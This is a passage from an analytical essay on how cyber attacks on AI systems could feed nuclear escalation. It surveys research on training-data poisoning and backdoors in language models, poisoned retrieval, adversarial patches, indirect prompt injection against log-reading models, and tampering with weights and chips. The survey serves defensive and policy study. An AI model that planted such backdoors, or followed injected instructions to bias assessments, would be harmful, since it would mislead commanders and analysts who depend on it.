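The victim might fear that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, the familiar problem of crisis stability. Acton added two other possibilities in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). In a "misinterpreted warning", the victim takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The United States might draw this conclusion even without fearing for its own missiles, because its missile defences use early-warning data and an enemy planning a nuclear strike would want to blind them. A "damage-limitation window" arises when the victim thinks it will soon lose the means to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, and feels pressure to attack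 them while it still can.

Malware can produce the same result by spreading further than the attacker intended. Attackers have to rely on intelligence about how the victim's networks connect, and they can seldom test the weapon on the real target. Shared training data gives an attack another way to spread. If the air force and the nuclear command train separate models on the same labelled images, poisoned labels will reach both, even if their networks aren't connected.

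The argument establishes a risk, but not that a government would respond with nuclear weapons. Russia did not do so after Ukraine struck its early-warning radars. That case is only a partial test, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have mistaken the strikes for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Acton's second premise also needs to be checked for each system, since a targeting tool that no nuclear command consults would not satisfy it. He had not studied how entangled other pairs of nuclear states were.

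Better technology can increase entanglement without anyone choosing it. Acton's example is the long-range glide weapon, which early-warning satellites are probably best placed to detect. If the United States deployed such weapons with conventional warheads, Russia's nuclear warning satellites would become useful in a conventional war, and American planners would have a new reason to attack them. Similarly, conventional forces could start using an AI system that improved nuclear warning, and the system could then become a target in a conventional war.

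### An advantage that cannot be revealed

In these cases the victim knows that something is wrong. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) consider undiscovered attacks more dangerous. A state must let rivals know about its missiles to deter them, and doing so does not make the missiles less destructive. But if it revealed a flaw in a rival's software, the rival would repair it. Cyber capabilities are therefore useful in war but poor deterrents. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem.

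An invented example shows how it could cause a war. Two states dispute something worth 100 units. Both think each has an even chance of winning a war, in which each side would suffer losses worth 30. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 30 = 20 to each, and both should prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 20.

Now one state secretly disables most of the other's forces. It expects a 95 per cent chance of victory and a loss of 5 units from fighting, so it will not accept less than 90. Its rival doesn't know this and still demands at least 20. Their minimum demands add up to 110 units out of 100, so no settlement can satisfy both, even though neither leader is irrational or panicking.

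If the attacker revealed what it had done and the victim could repair the damage, the odds would return to even. If the victim could not repair the damage, it would expect to lose and accept the remaining 10. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore think that discovering an intrusion may encourage compromise, contrary to the usual fear that a government will use its weapons before it loses them.

In a nuclear crisis, better odds of victory matter less than the damage from retaliation. An attacker that still expected retaliation to do it 300 units of damage would rather settle than fight, even with a 95 per cent chance of winning. A hidden intrusion rules out a settlement only if it leads the attacker to expect little retaliation.

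A backdoor planted in an AI model could leave two rivals with opposite beliefs about whether one of them would detect an attack. Suppose one side makes its rival's warning software ignore missiles that give off a chosen signal. The rival's engineers test the software and find nothing, because the signal never appears in their tests. The rival's leaders enter a crisis believing they would see an attack coming, while the other side's leaders believe the rival would not. Telling the rival about the backdoor would only prompt it to go back to an older model.

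The attacker's leaders could also be wrong. They cannot test the backdoor without risking discovery, and the rival may have replaced the model since they planted it. Lindsay lists overconfidence in such an attack as a separate route to war. He also describes a "cyber effectiveness window", in which wartime changes to the victim's systems gradually make an intrusion useless, so the attacker has a reason to act quickly. Frequent updates to AI models could create the same pressure before a war begins.

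States have wanted this kind of advantage for a long time. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents about CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme. An East German intelligence officer obtained the documents, allegedly from a NATO source. The plans included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The plans made sense only together with a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would otherwise restore its communications and expect the worst. The details remain sketchy, and they do not prove that the United States could have carried out the plans.

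Lindsay compares 21 ways cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation. He rates four as plausible, twelve as possible and five as unlikely or not plausible. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous because it is the only one that leaders on both sides could not escape by thinking clearly. These ratings are one scholar's judgement, and he stresses that all the scenarios are very unlikely. Stuxnet took years of preparation to damage part of Iran's fuel cycle, and he expects the command system of a working nuclear force to be a harder target.

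### Fault or attack?

Attribution means establishing whether an attack happened and who carried it out. The first is especially difficult with AI. When someone tampers with an ordinary program, investigators can compare it with a clean copy and look for altered instructions. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from a huge number of values set during training, and investigators can seldom tell from them why the model mistook a missile launcher for a fuel truck. If the attacker poisoned the data before training, there may be no clean copy, and every file will match the developer's own because the developer trained the model on the poisoned data.

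Sound models also make such mistakes, especially when conditions differ from those in their training data. A crisis brings many unfamiliar conditions at once, as the opponent moves vehicles to new places and covers them with new camouflage.

Suppose a tampered model makes a certain error 80 per cent of the time, and a sound one makes it 20 per cent of the time in the unfamiliar conditions of a crisis. An officer who had put the chance of tampering at 5 per cent should raise it to 17 per cent after seeing the error. A colleague who had started at 30 per cent should raise it to 63 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the colleague may take the matter to the defence minister, while the first officer will only call a technician.

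Acton notes that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown that would otherwise be seen as their own fault. A government that doubts it could detect a sophisticated attack can also reasonably suspect one when nothing seems wrong. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, Cimbala (2022) argues that shorter decision times make both undetected attacks and false alarms more likely.

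If a government mistakes an error in its own software for a rival's cyber attack, it may retaliate for an attack that never happened. The rival would see the retaliation as unprovoked, and its denials would be unconvincing because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. The accusing government might also shut down an uncompromised system when it most needs it. Or it might authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in case the leadership is cut off (predelegation). Acton warns that an officer with this authority could mistake a local communications failure for an attack.

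Mistaking an attack for a fault causes less trouble at first, because nobody retaliates. But the staff may retrain the model on the same poisoned data and keep trusting it. The attacker keeps the hidden advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, and can strike again by surprise. If investigators find the intrusion during a crisis, every unexplained error of the previous year may look like part of a plan.

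Governments can also recognise an attack but blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered a hack of military networks. According to the White House official Richard Clarke, they assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton uses the case to show how officials consider fewer suspects during a crisis, although he does not report any resulting retaliation.

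Lindsay doubts that mistaken attribution could lead to nuclear war, because leaders would have to be very gullible. He points to the hundreds, if not thousands, of false alarms in the history of nuclear command, none of which led to a decision to launch. Acton accepts that doubt about who was responsible might restrain a government. A wrong accusation seems more likely to lead to a counter-hack or a higher alert level than directly to a nuclear strike, but those steps can alarm a rival.

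### Schneider on the shape of networks

How serious an intrusion's effects are also depends on what it reaches. Schneider argues that research on cyber operations and nuclear weapons too often rests on untested assumptions and mostly ignores how networks are built. She compares networks that depend on a few large hubs with networks that have many small hubs and many routes between them, and asks whether nuclear and conventional forces share the same networks.

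| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small hubs, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional parts shared | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional parts separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

In her account, deliberate escalation depends on the attacker being certain of the result. An attacker that can see that a purely nuclear network depends on a few hubs knows what it would gain by disabling them. Complicated and shared networks make the result harder to predict, which discourages a planned first strike but makes misreading and error more likely.

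Sensing has changed the most. For most of the nuclear age, missile warning relied on a few satellites. Losing them would have been disastrous, but they rarely served conventional forces as well, so an enemy was unlikely to hit them by mistake. Digital forces now draw on many different sensors, so disabling one achieves little, and software can discard a false reading that the others contradict. AI can help forces keep track of what is happening when some sensors fail.

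The weakness has moved to the centres that process all this data, often for both nuclear and conventional users. An attacker could cut a centre's power or cooling, but backups should keep the disruption short. Breaking into its communication links is difficult and often requires physical access. Schneider worries most about false data, because few operators understand the algorithms that sort the information, and one small manipulation could lead them to distrust everything the system produces. Agreement among many sensors is therefore weak evidence if an intruder has corrupted the software that compares them.

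The United States and Russia have fewer weapons platforms than in the Cold War, France relies on only submarines and aircraft, and Britain carries its own nuclear weapons on submarines alone. Scarce platforms are more likely to have both nuclear and conventional missions, which makes them attractive targets in a conventional war, although Acton notes that Britain has no delivery systems that serve both purposes. The worst case would be a hidden flaw in a component that many weapons share, such as a chip, because an attacker might then believe it could strike first without suffering retaliation. Planting such a flaw would take years of work inside the supply chain. Schneider thinks a more likely case is a fault or intrusion on an aircraft already on alert that leaves its crew unsure whether an attack has begun.

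Command is designed to have the fewest hubs. Only a few people can order a launch, which prevents a rogue officer from starting a war but makes losing those people or their communications extremely serious. Schneider judges command centres to be the hardest targets for a cyberattack and the most dangerous if an attack succeeds. Of the links between them, cables on home territory are the most secure but work only where someone can reach a connection. Fixed satellite links are easier to disrupt than moving radio links.

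Schneider's argument about sensing supports her view that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous, but she also makes the stronger claim that manipulating data could make the chance of accidental nuclear use "extraordinarily high". The same article reports that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber weaknesses. Distrust may therefore lead officers to wait, unless weapons are already on alert and subordinates can fire them.

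Schneider's own claims also remain hypotheses. She derives them from network theory and public descriptions of nuclear forces, whose real layouts are secret. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had already noted that research could not yet show which routes from technology to instability were more likely.

### Could entanglement restrain both sides?

Some scholars argue instead that shared networks can discourage attacks, because an attacker has more to fear from damaging a military system that also supports civilian life or nuclear command. Schneider attributes the civilian version of this argument to Joseph Nye and Jon Lindsay. Despite his warnings, Acton thinks officials who understood how a rival might misread an attack on a shared system could choose less provocative war plans.

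An attacker can deliberately avoid systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces only if it knows which ones do. The United States has acknowledged that some of its warning and communication systems serve both, but China and Russia disclose less. AI decision support could make shared systems harder to identify, because new users can start receiving an intelligence product without any change to the equipment. A targeting system might begin to inform nuclear assessments months after an enemy had planned an attack on it.

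A state may know that an attack risks escalation and still carry it out if the military need is great. NATO has few forces in the Baltic states and would have to send reinforcements quickly if Russia attacked. Acton expects the United States would probably strike command and intelligence systems deep inside Russia to gain time, even though this could affect Russia's nuclear command. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states in advance would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would consider it provocative.

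States also show less restraint in spying than in sabotage. Lindsay argues that states limit cyberattacks partly to keep their access to a rival's systems and to preserve networks they use themselves. Both motives discourage sabotage, but the first encourages intruders to stay hidden for years, which leaves more intrusions for a rival to find in a crisis. A Cato Institute paper on the first Trump administration's cyber policy described cyber operations until then as mainly the work of spies building long-term access. It warned that a shift towards military raids could make escalation more likely.

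Separating nuclear from conventional networks would not remove the danger either. In Schneider's scheme, a separate nuclear network with only a few hubs carries the highest risk of deliberate escalation, because an attacker knows what it is hitting. Sharing that network with conventional forces would make a planned first strike less attractive but make it easier to damage nuclear command by mistake.

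## Laboratory experiments: corrupting models and their data

Theories about misread intrusions and first strikes assume that an attacker can make an opponent's software err in ways that help the attacker. Researchers test this assumption in laboratory experiments, usually by giving the attacker access from the start.

Experiments vary greatly in how much access they give the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes among attackers who can only type questions into a model, those who control web pages or emails it may later read, and those who can influence its training data. Other attackers tamper with the finished model or the machine that runs it. An opponent who wants a recognition system to overlook six missile trucks could mislabel trucks in its training data, plant a false report among the files it consults, cover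 the trucks with a misleading pattern, or change the system's stored numbers.

### Training data

A model learns by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until that output fits the training data. Someone who adds to the data can therefore change the weights without touching the developer's computers. Let D be the clean data and Z the documents an attacker adds. Training on D alone would produce a model M₀, and training on D and Z together produces M. To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for a set Z of at most n documents that

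maximises P[M(x + t) = y] while keeping M(x) ≈ M₀(x)

Here x is any ordinary input, t is the trigger and y is the output the attacker wants. The model should produce y as often as possible when the trigger appears, and otherwise behave as if nobody had interfered. The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden in ordinary tests.

Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of how much training data there was. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250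 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each contained a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

A poisoned model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text at all other times. The team chose this harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure during training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 indicated visibly worse output. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The experiment covered 72 models, including variations in the amount of clean text and three repetitions of each set-up.

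In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest model and the largest. The smallest learned from about 12 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest from 260 billion, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest one's. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be much harder to poison. With documents of the same length, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data would take about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

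Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The choice of trigger probably matters too. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so additional clean text contains little that contradicts the poisoned documents.

The team found the same pattern in smaller follow-up experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German when it met a trigger phrase, and similar phrases rarely set it off. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed. Armed forces that adapt a commercial model with their own data may therefore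 get less protection from a large clean dataset than its size suggests.

In all these experiments, the attacker could write the poisoned documents freely, and every one of them reached the model. Anthropic, in its account of the study, considers getting chosen material into a training set harder for attackers than producing enough of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard this is for comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments because posting them on real sites could have harmed users. About 3.4 per cent of the sampled pages had comment sections. Text extraction kept 72 per cent of the planted comments, and the developer's filters kept 5.5 per cent of the pages containing those comments. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance that any one attempt succeeds, so an attacker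 would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data.

Automated posting makes that feasible, but only against models that learn from the open web. A military image model learns from labelled pictures that the public cannot add to. The experiments with 250 documents tested only language models, so they do not show how many false labels would make an image model overlook a missile truck.

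### From gibberish to a strategic bias

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a harmful command on its user's computer. This is more dangerous than making software print nonsense, which a headquarters would quickly notice. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then put each model through three further stages of clean training, which turned it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

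The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name, and the command would have downloaded and run a program the attacker chose. For 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, the poisoned models never produced it. They also did as well as clean models on general tests. At the largest size, the poisoned model averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model 58.3 per cent.

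One success in 32 attempts is a reasonable standard for an attacker who gets many chances, but an intelligence analyst may ask a question only once. The 92.7 per cent figure alone is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8 per cent on a single attempt.

The main experiment also used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues report that the largest model still produced the command for some prompts when they cut the poisoned share to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. This result is much weaker than the reliable backdoor in the gibberish experiment, but it suggests that a small amount of poisoned text can teach a model to produce a specific command, not only gibberish.

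A rare string of characters triggered the backdoor for only 10.5 per cent of prompts in the largest model, and an attacker would have to place the string where the agent would read it. The file path worked far better, and the attacker did not have to insert it because the victim's own request contained it. A backdoor in military software might respond to the name of a port or a missile brigade that analysts type every day. This is conjecture, because the experiment planted a fixed command and intelligence assessments vary much more.

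Suppose an attacker wants a model to underestimate how likely one country is to attack another. This bias has no trigger, so in the notation above, M(x) has to differ from M₀(x) for every question about that country and stay close to it for every other question. The poisoned documents have to counteract everything else the model has read about the country, whereas with a nonsense trigger phrase there is nothing to counteract. The error must also be large enough to change a decision but small enough to look like a reasonable judgement.

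Graf and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by trying to make models prefer one company to a rival. They used three pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 to test whether the preference carried over to new questions. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of their training text.

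At the highest dose, the largest model favoured the chosen company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. The team then gave both models instruction tuning, the clean training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. For the second-largest model, the gap fell from 20.7 points to 0.9, while the smallest kept about 40 per cent of the effect.

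Larger models were better at keeping Hu and colleagues' triggered command but worse at keeping Graf and colleagues' general preference. One possible reason for the difference is that clean training rarely includes the trigger, so it leaves the command intact, but it constantly adjusts how a model answers ordinary questions. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and neither tested a model near the size of today's leading ones.

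Unlike gibberish, a false belief has the advantage of looking like normal text. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. A strategic bias might therefore be easier to get past the filters, though harder to keep in the finished model.

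Experiments still focus on behaviours that are easy to score. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) again uses gibberish and language switching. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned models, is closer to intelligence work. Its poison makes a model insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into its answers, or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. A misplaced country name is still easier to define than a biased estimate of a government's intentions.

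*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The same caution applies to strategic bias. The result removes one reason for thinking large models are safe, which is that their training data would dilute the poison, but the other difficulties remain.

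### Stored reference material

Many language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, picks the few that best match the question, and passes them to the model along with the question. An organisation can therefore add new reports without retraining the model, but an attacker can also add false ones in the same way.

Suppose a collection holds a million reports and the software retrieves five for each question. A few false reports could be enough for an attacker to mislead an analyst about one missile base, if those reports match questions about the base closely enough to be among the five. But the attacker has to guess what the analyst will ask, and genuine reports may still take some of the five places.

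*ER-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on models with long-term memory, cites the earlier PoisonedRAG experiment as evidence that planted documents can reliably corrupt answers to targeted questions. *ER-MIA* extends the idea to the notes that some systems save about past conversations and consult in later ones. A false note can affect answers long after the conversation that produced it, which makes the error hard to trace.

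The attacker doesn't need access to the model for this, only a way to put text into something the model consults. That might take a stolen account or a disloyal employee if the source is a classified archive, but only a website if the system consults saved web pages, as GenAI.mil does. Deleting the false document should end the attack, unless someone has already copied its claims into other reports. An analyst can also see the false text by opening the cited source, whereas a bias hidden in a model's weights can't be seen this way.

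### What the camera sees

An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes what it looks at. Let f be a finished model, x an image and y the correct answer. The attacker searches among the changes that are physically possible, a set S, for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in S

If the attacker can edit the image file, S may include tiny changes to any pixel. S is much smaller if the attacker can only put something on a truck's roof, and one fixed pattern then has to work from different heights and angles and in changing light. A pattern that works in digital tests may therefore fail on a real truck.

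Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how well patterns designed on a computer work once printed. The patterns were meant to lower a detector's confidence that an object is present. The design method penalised colours that printers cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Woo and Lee printed the patterns, laid them on or around cars, and photographed the cars from above. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used older model that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars.

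In tests on a computer, patterns placed around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by up to 85.5 per cent on average. In real photographs, the pattern on the roof was more effective and reduced confidence to between about 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, apparently because it was more consistently visible to the camera. Simulating bad weather while designing the patterns did not necessarily improve them. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) deals with the same physical limits, including the range of colours that inks can produce, for cameras that look almost straight down.

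Whether lower confidence hides the vehicle depends on the system's reporting threshold. Suppose the detector normally assigns a car 90 per cent confidence, and the roof pattern reduces that to between 18 and 31 per cent. A system that reports anything above 50 per cent would miss the car, while one that reports anything above 15 per cent would still find it. The lower threshold would also produce far more false alarms, the trade-off that Schelling found in warning systems.

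Woo and Lee gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, including its weights, which they describe as a way to find the upper limit of the vulnerability. A real opponent might have to steal the model first, or design patterns against a similar one and hope they also work on the target. The pattern is also conspicuous to people, who may still recognise a truck with a strange roof. But an intruder who has secretly copied a recognition model would have roughly the knowledge the experiment assumes.

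### What the language model reads

People can attack a language model with ordinary sentences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes this weakness to the way these models process instructions and untrusted data together, in the same context. If a document contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may obey it as if the user had given it. This attack, called prompt injection, is direct when a malicious user types the order and indirect when the order arrives in a web page, email or other file that an innocent user asks the model to read.

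Poisoned retrieval gives the model false information, such as a report that a missile base is empty. Prompt injection instead uses planted text to change the model's task, for example through a hidden instruction to leave the base out of every summary. An attacker can combine the two by planting an instruction in a document that the software will retrieve.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) applies indirect prompt injection to computer security. In many organisations, software logs network activity and a language model reads the latest entries. The model labels each event as harmless or malicious, summarises incidents or recommends a response. The attacker in the study has no password or access to the internal network, and can only send messages to public servers. Those servers log parts of the messages, so the model reads the attacker's words.

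The attacker wants the model to label an attack as harmless, omit it from a summary or recommend doing nothing. The study assumes that the attacker knows a language model will read the records but does not know its exact instructions. It also assumes that the model cannot take any action itself. A misleading summary could still delay the response or misdirect a human analyst.

Intelligence work is much like this set-up. Analysts read intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts, some of them written by an opponent. Language models that summarise this material would read the opponent's words too. No publicly known experiment from 2026 attacks a model on a military task, although armed forces may have run such tests in secret. *Poisoning the Watchtower* is probably the closest published match, but its results come from network records and may not apply to intelligence reports,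 which are longer and usually come with information about their source.

### Weights and hardware

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can corrupt it without training it on examples. Attackers often have this opportunity before the model reaches its user, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, modify and pass on. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). When the altered model ran as a programming assistant and received the trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials.

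Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts by altering only about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper, also described by Help Net Security, that no amount of testing a model's behaviour can establish that it is the model its developer released. They recommend first checking the model's cryptographic signature. This would detect changes made after publication but not poisoned training data.

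Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack in which researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. They changed the weights of at most three neurons, the small units that make up the model, so that those neurons gave unusually high values when a trigger appeared in an image. On its own, the altered model still classified such images correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. One small circuit in the chip detected the high values, and a second then forced the model to choose the wrong answer.

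In the simplest version of the attack, the altered model running on the altered chip misclassified every image that contained the trigger, in all four datasets the team tried. Accuracy on normal images fell by a few per cent at most. Two programs designed to find tampered models did not detect the attack, because the model contained no error. Retraining the model did not remove the backdoor either. The attack requires access to both the model and the design or manufacture of the chip. A state might obtain this access through a supplier, but an ordinary hacker probably could not.

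Researchers at the security company Eclypsium remotely changed the weights of a running model in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News in 2026. The altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second demonstration, a model on tampered hardware told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said that the attack took less than a minute and that the user would notice nothing.

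The attacker must first be on a network with access to either a data processing unit (a small computer that helps run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (which lets administrators control a server remotely). Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then use the data processing unit to read and change the contents of the server's memory, including the model.

Nvidia replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory-access protections can block this route. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how people configure and use them. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One described the method as fundamentally the same as other attacks that use direct memory access.

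The method does seem to have precedents. Lyakhov's Eclypsium conference talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, presents an attack that starts from an Nvidia data processing unit and reaches the memory of the server behind it. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 weaknesses in the management controller software they examined. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that about one in three controllers in a sample of commercial internal networks was easy to break into after a researcher revealed new flaws in 2026. The Taiwan demonstration's result is more novel than its method, since it used a known hardware weakness to produce a false strategic estimate.

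This is the only one of these experiments that corrupted the kind of judgement deterrence depends on, so the missing details matter. CNN's report does not name the model or give the probabilities before and after. A vast increase could mean a rise from 1 to 20 per cent or from 10 to 90. The report also does not say whether the altered model exaggerated the risk of other wars. If it did, an analyst who asked about a few unrelated countries might notice the fault. A change that affected only Taiwan would be far more precise and much harder to detect. Without that information, the demonstration shows that tampering with memory can change a strategic estimate, but not that an attacker can set the estimate at will.

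### Availability

Making a model useless is easier than making it give wrong but convincing answers. Red Hot Cyber's *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack that disturbs the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor until individual bits change their value. The attack cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. A single changed bit can be enough, because computers store a weight partly as an exponent. One wrong bit in the exponent can make the weight enormously larger, and the error then spreads through the rest of the calculation.

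The attacker did not need direct access to the victim's data but had to run a program on a processor shared with other users. That is more plausible in a commercial cloud than on a separate military server. If a model's accuracy were below 1 per cent, its users would also probably notice within minutes and stop relying on it.

An attacker may care more about when a system fails than about how well the failure is hidden. The gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study would let such an attacker choose the moment, because a trigger phrase sets it off. Anthropic points out that someone could place the phrase on chosen websites to make a model unusable whenever it retrieves them. An opponent could also put the phrase in messages it expects the other side to intercept, and wait for a crisis to send them. Staff would see the failure at once but might not learn its cause for days.

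Anyone allowed to query a model can also try to overload it. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* lists this among the attacks open to ordinary users and gives request limits as one defence. The published experiments on decision support cover such outages much less than false output, perhaps because a failed system leaves researchers little to measure.

### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Stealth | Precision | Persistence | Access assumed |
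|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | Hidden until the trigger appears, then obvious | One crude response to one phrase | Survival through later training stages untested | Can add about 250 documents to the training data |
| Backdoor in an agent (Hu and colleagues) | No sign in ordinary tests | One fixed command | Survived three stages of clean training | Can write up to 0.1% of the training text |
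| Preference without a trigger (Graf and colleagues) | Resembles normal text and opinion | A general tilt | Mostly lost in the larger models | Can write up to 0.1% of the training text |
| Poisoned reference material (*ER-MIA*) | Visible to anyone who opens the source | Answers to chosen questions | Until someone removes the text | Can add text to a source the model consults |
| Printed pattern (Woo and Lee) | Conspicuous to people | Hides the vehicle that carries it | While the pattern is in view and the model stays the same | Full knowledge of the detector |
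| Prompt injection (*Poisoning the Watchtower*) | Visible in the original record | Aims at one label, summary or recommendation | While the model reads the text | Can send messages to a public server |
| Model and chip backdoor (Help Net Security) | Passed two checks for tampering | A chosen wrong answer | Survived retraining | Can alter the model and the chip |
| Weights changed in memory (Scripps News) | Invisible to the user | Raised one estimate by an unreported amount | Probably until someone reloads a clean copy | Can reach management hardware, with protections off |
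| Bits changed in memory (Red Hot Cyber) | Obvious | None | Probably until someone reloads a clean copy | Can run a program on the same processor |

Attacks that outsiders can carry out leave evidence, such as a strange roof, a false report or an instruction in a network record, that a person could find by looking at the original. These attacks rely on people reading only what the software gives them. Staff who check 1,000 recommendations an hour may do that, so even a poorly disguised attack could succeed.

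Changes to weights and chips leave nothing for an analyst to see, but they require much more access. The hardware backdoor offers the best combination of stealth, precision and persistence, but the attacker has to be inside two supply chains years before the crisis in which it would be useful. By then the victim may have replaced the chip or the model. Changing weights in memory takes less preparation and gives the attacker more control over the timing. But if the victim restarts the system from a clean copy, the attacker probably has to break in again.

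The success rates cannot be ranked because each experiment defines success differently. In one, the chance of one harmful command in 32 attempts was 92.7 per cent; in another, a detector's confidence fell to a fifth of its normal level. Neither figure is the probability that a commander would be misled.

Most of the experiments also test attacks on a single model, while a military system combines several sources. If a pattern hid the six trucks from the image model 80 per cent of the time, and a separate radar had a 70 per cent chance of detecting them, both would miss the trucks only 24 per cent of the time. This assumes that the two systems fail independently and share no corrupted source.

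## Field tests and audits: how hard military AI is to reach

Laboratory experiments usually give the attacker whatever access the attack requires. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, examined which attacks an enemy could carry out in a war. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. Many required too much knowledge of the target system or a way of reaching it that an enemy would not have. Older methods of deception were often cheaper and more effective.

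### Hiding a Jeep

In the study's scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. People can examine only a small share of this material, so AI searches all of it and people check whatever it reports. The enemy wants the AI to report nothing. The researchers assumed that the enemy was not inside US networks, where it could do far more damage than by altering a few pixels. The enemy therefore had to change the vehicle or the signals the vehicle gave off.

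They first measured how much an attacker would need to know about a model. They trained a simple image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time on a standard set of tiny pictures, then attacked it by altering the pixels. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker without the training data or the design had to practise on a substitute model, but still cut accuracy to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore made the attack harder but did not stop it. However, these attackers could change every pixel, which nobody can do to a picture that an enemy drone is taking.

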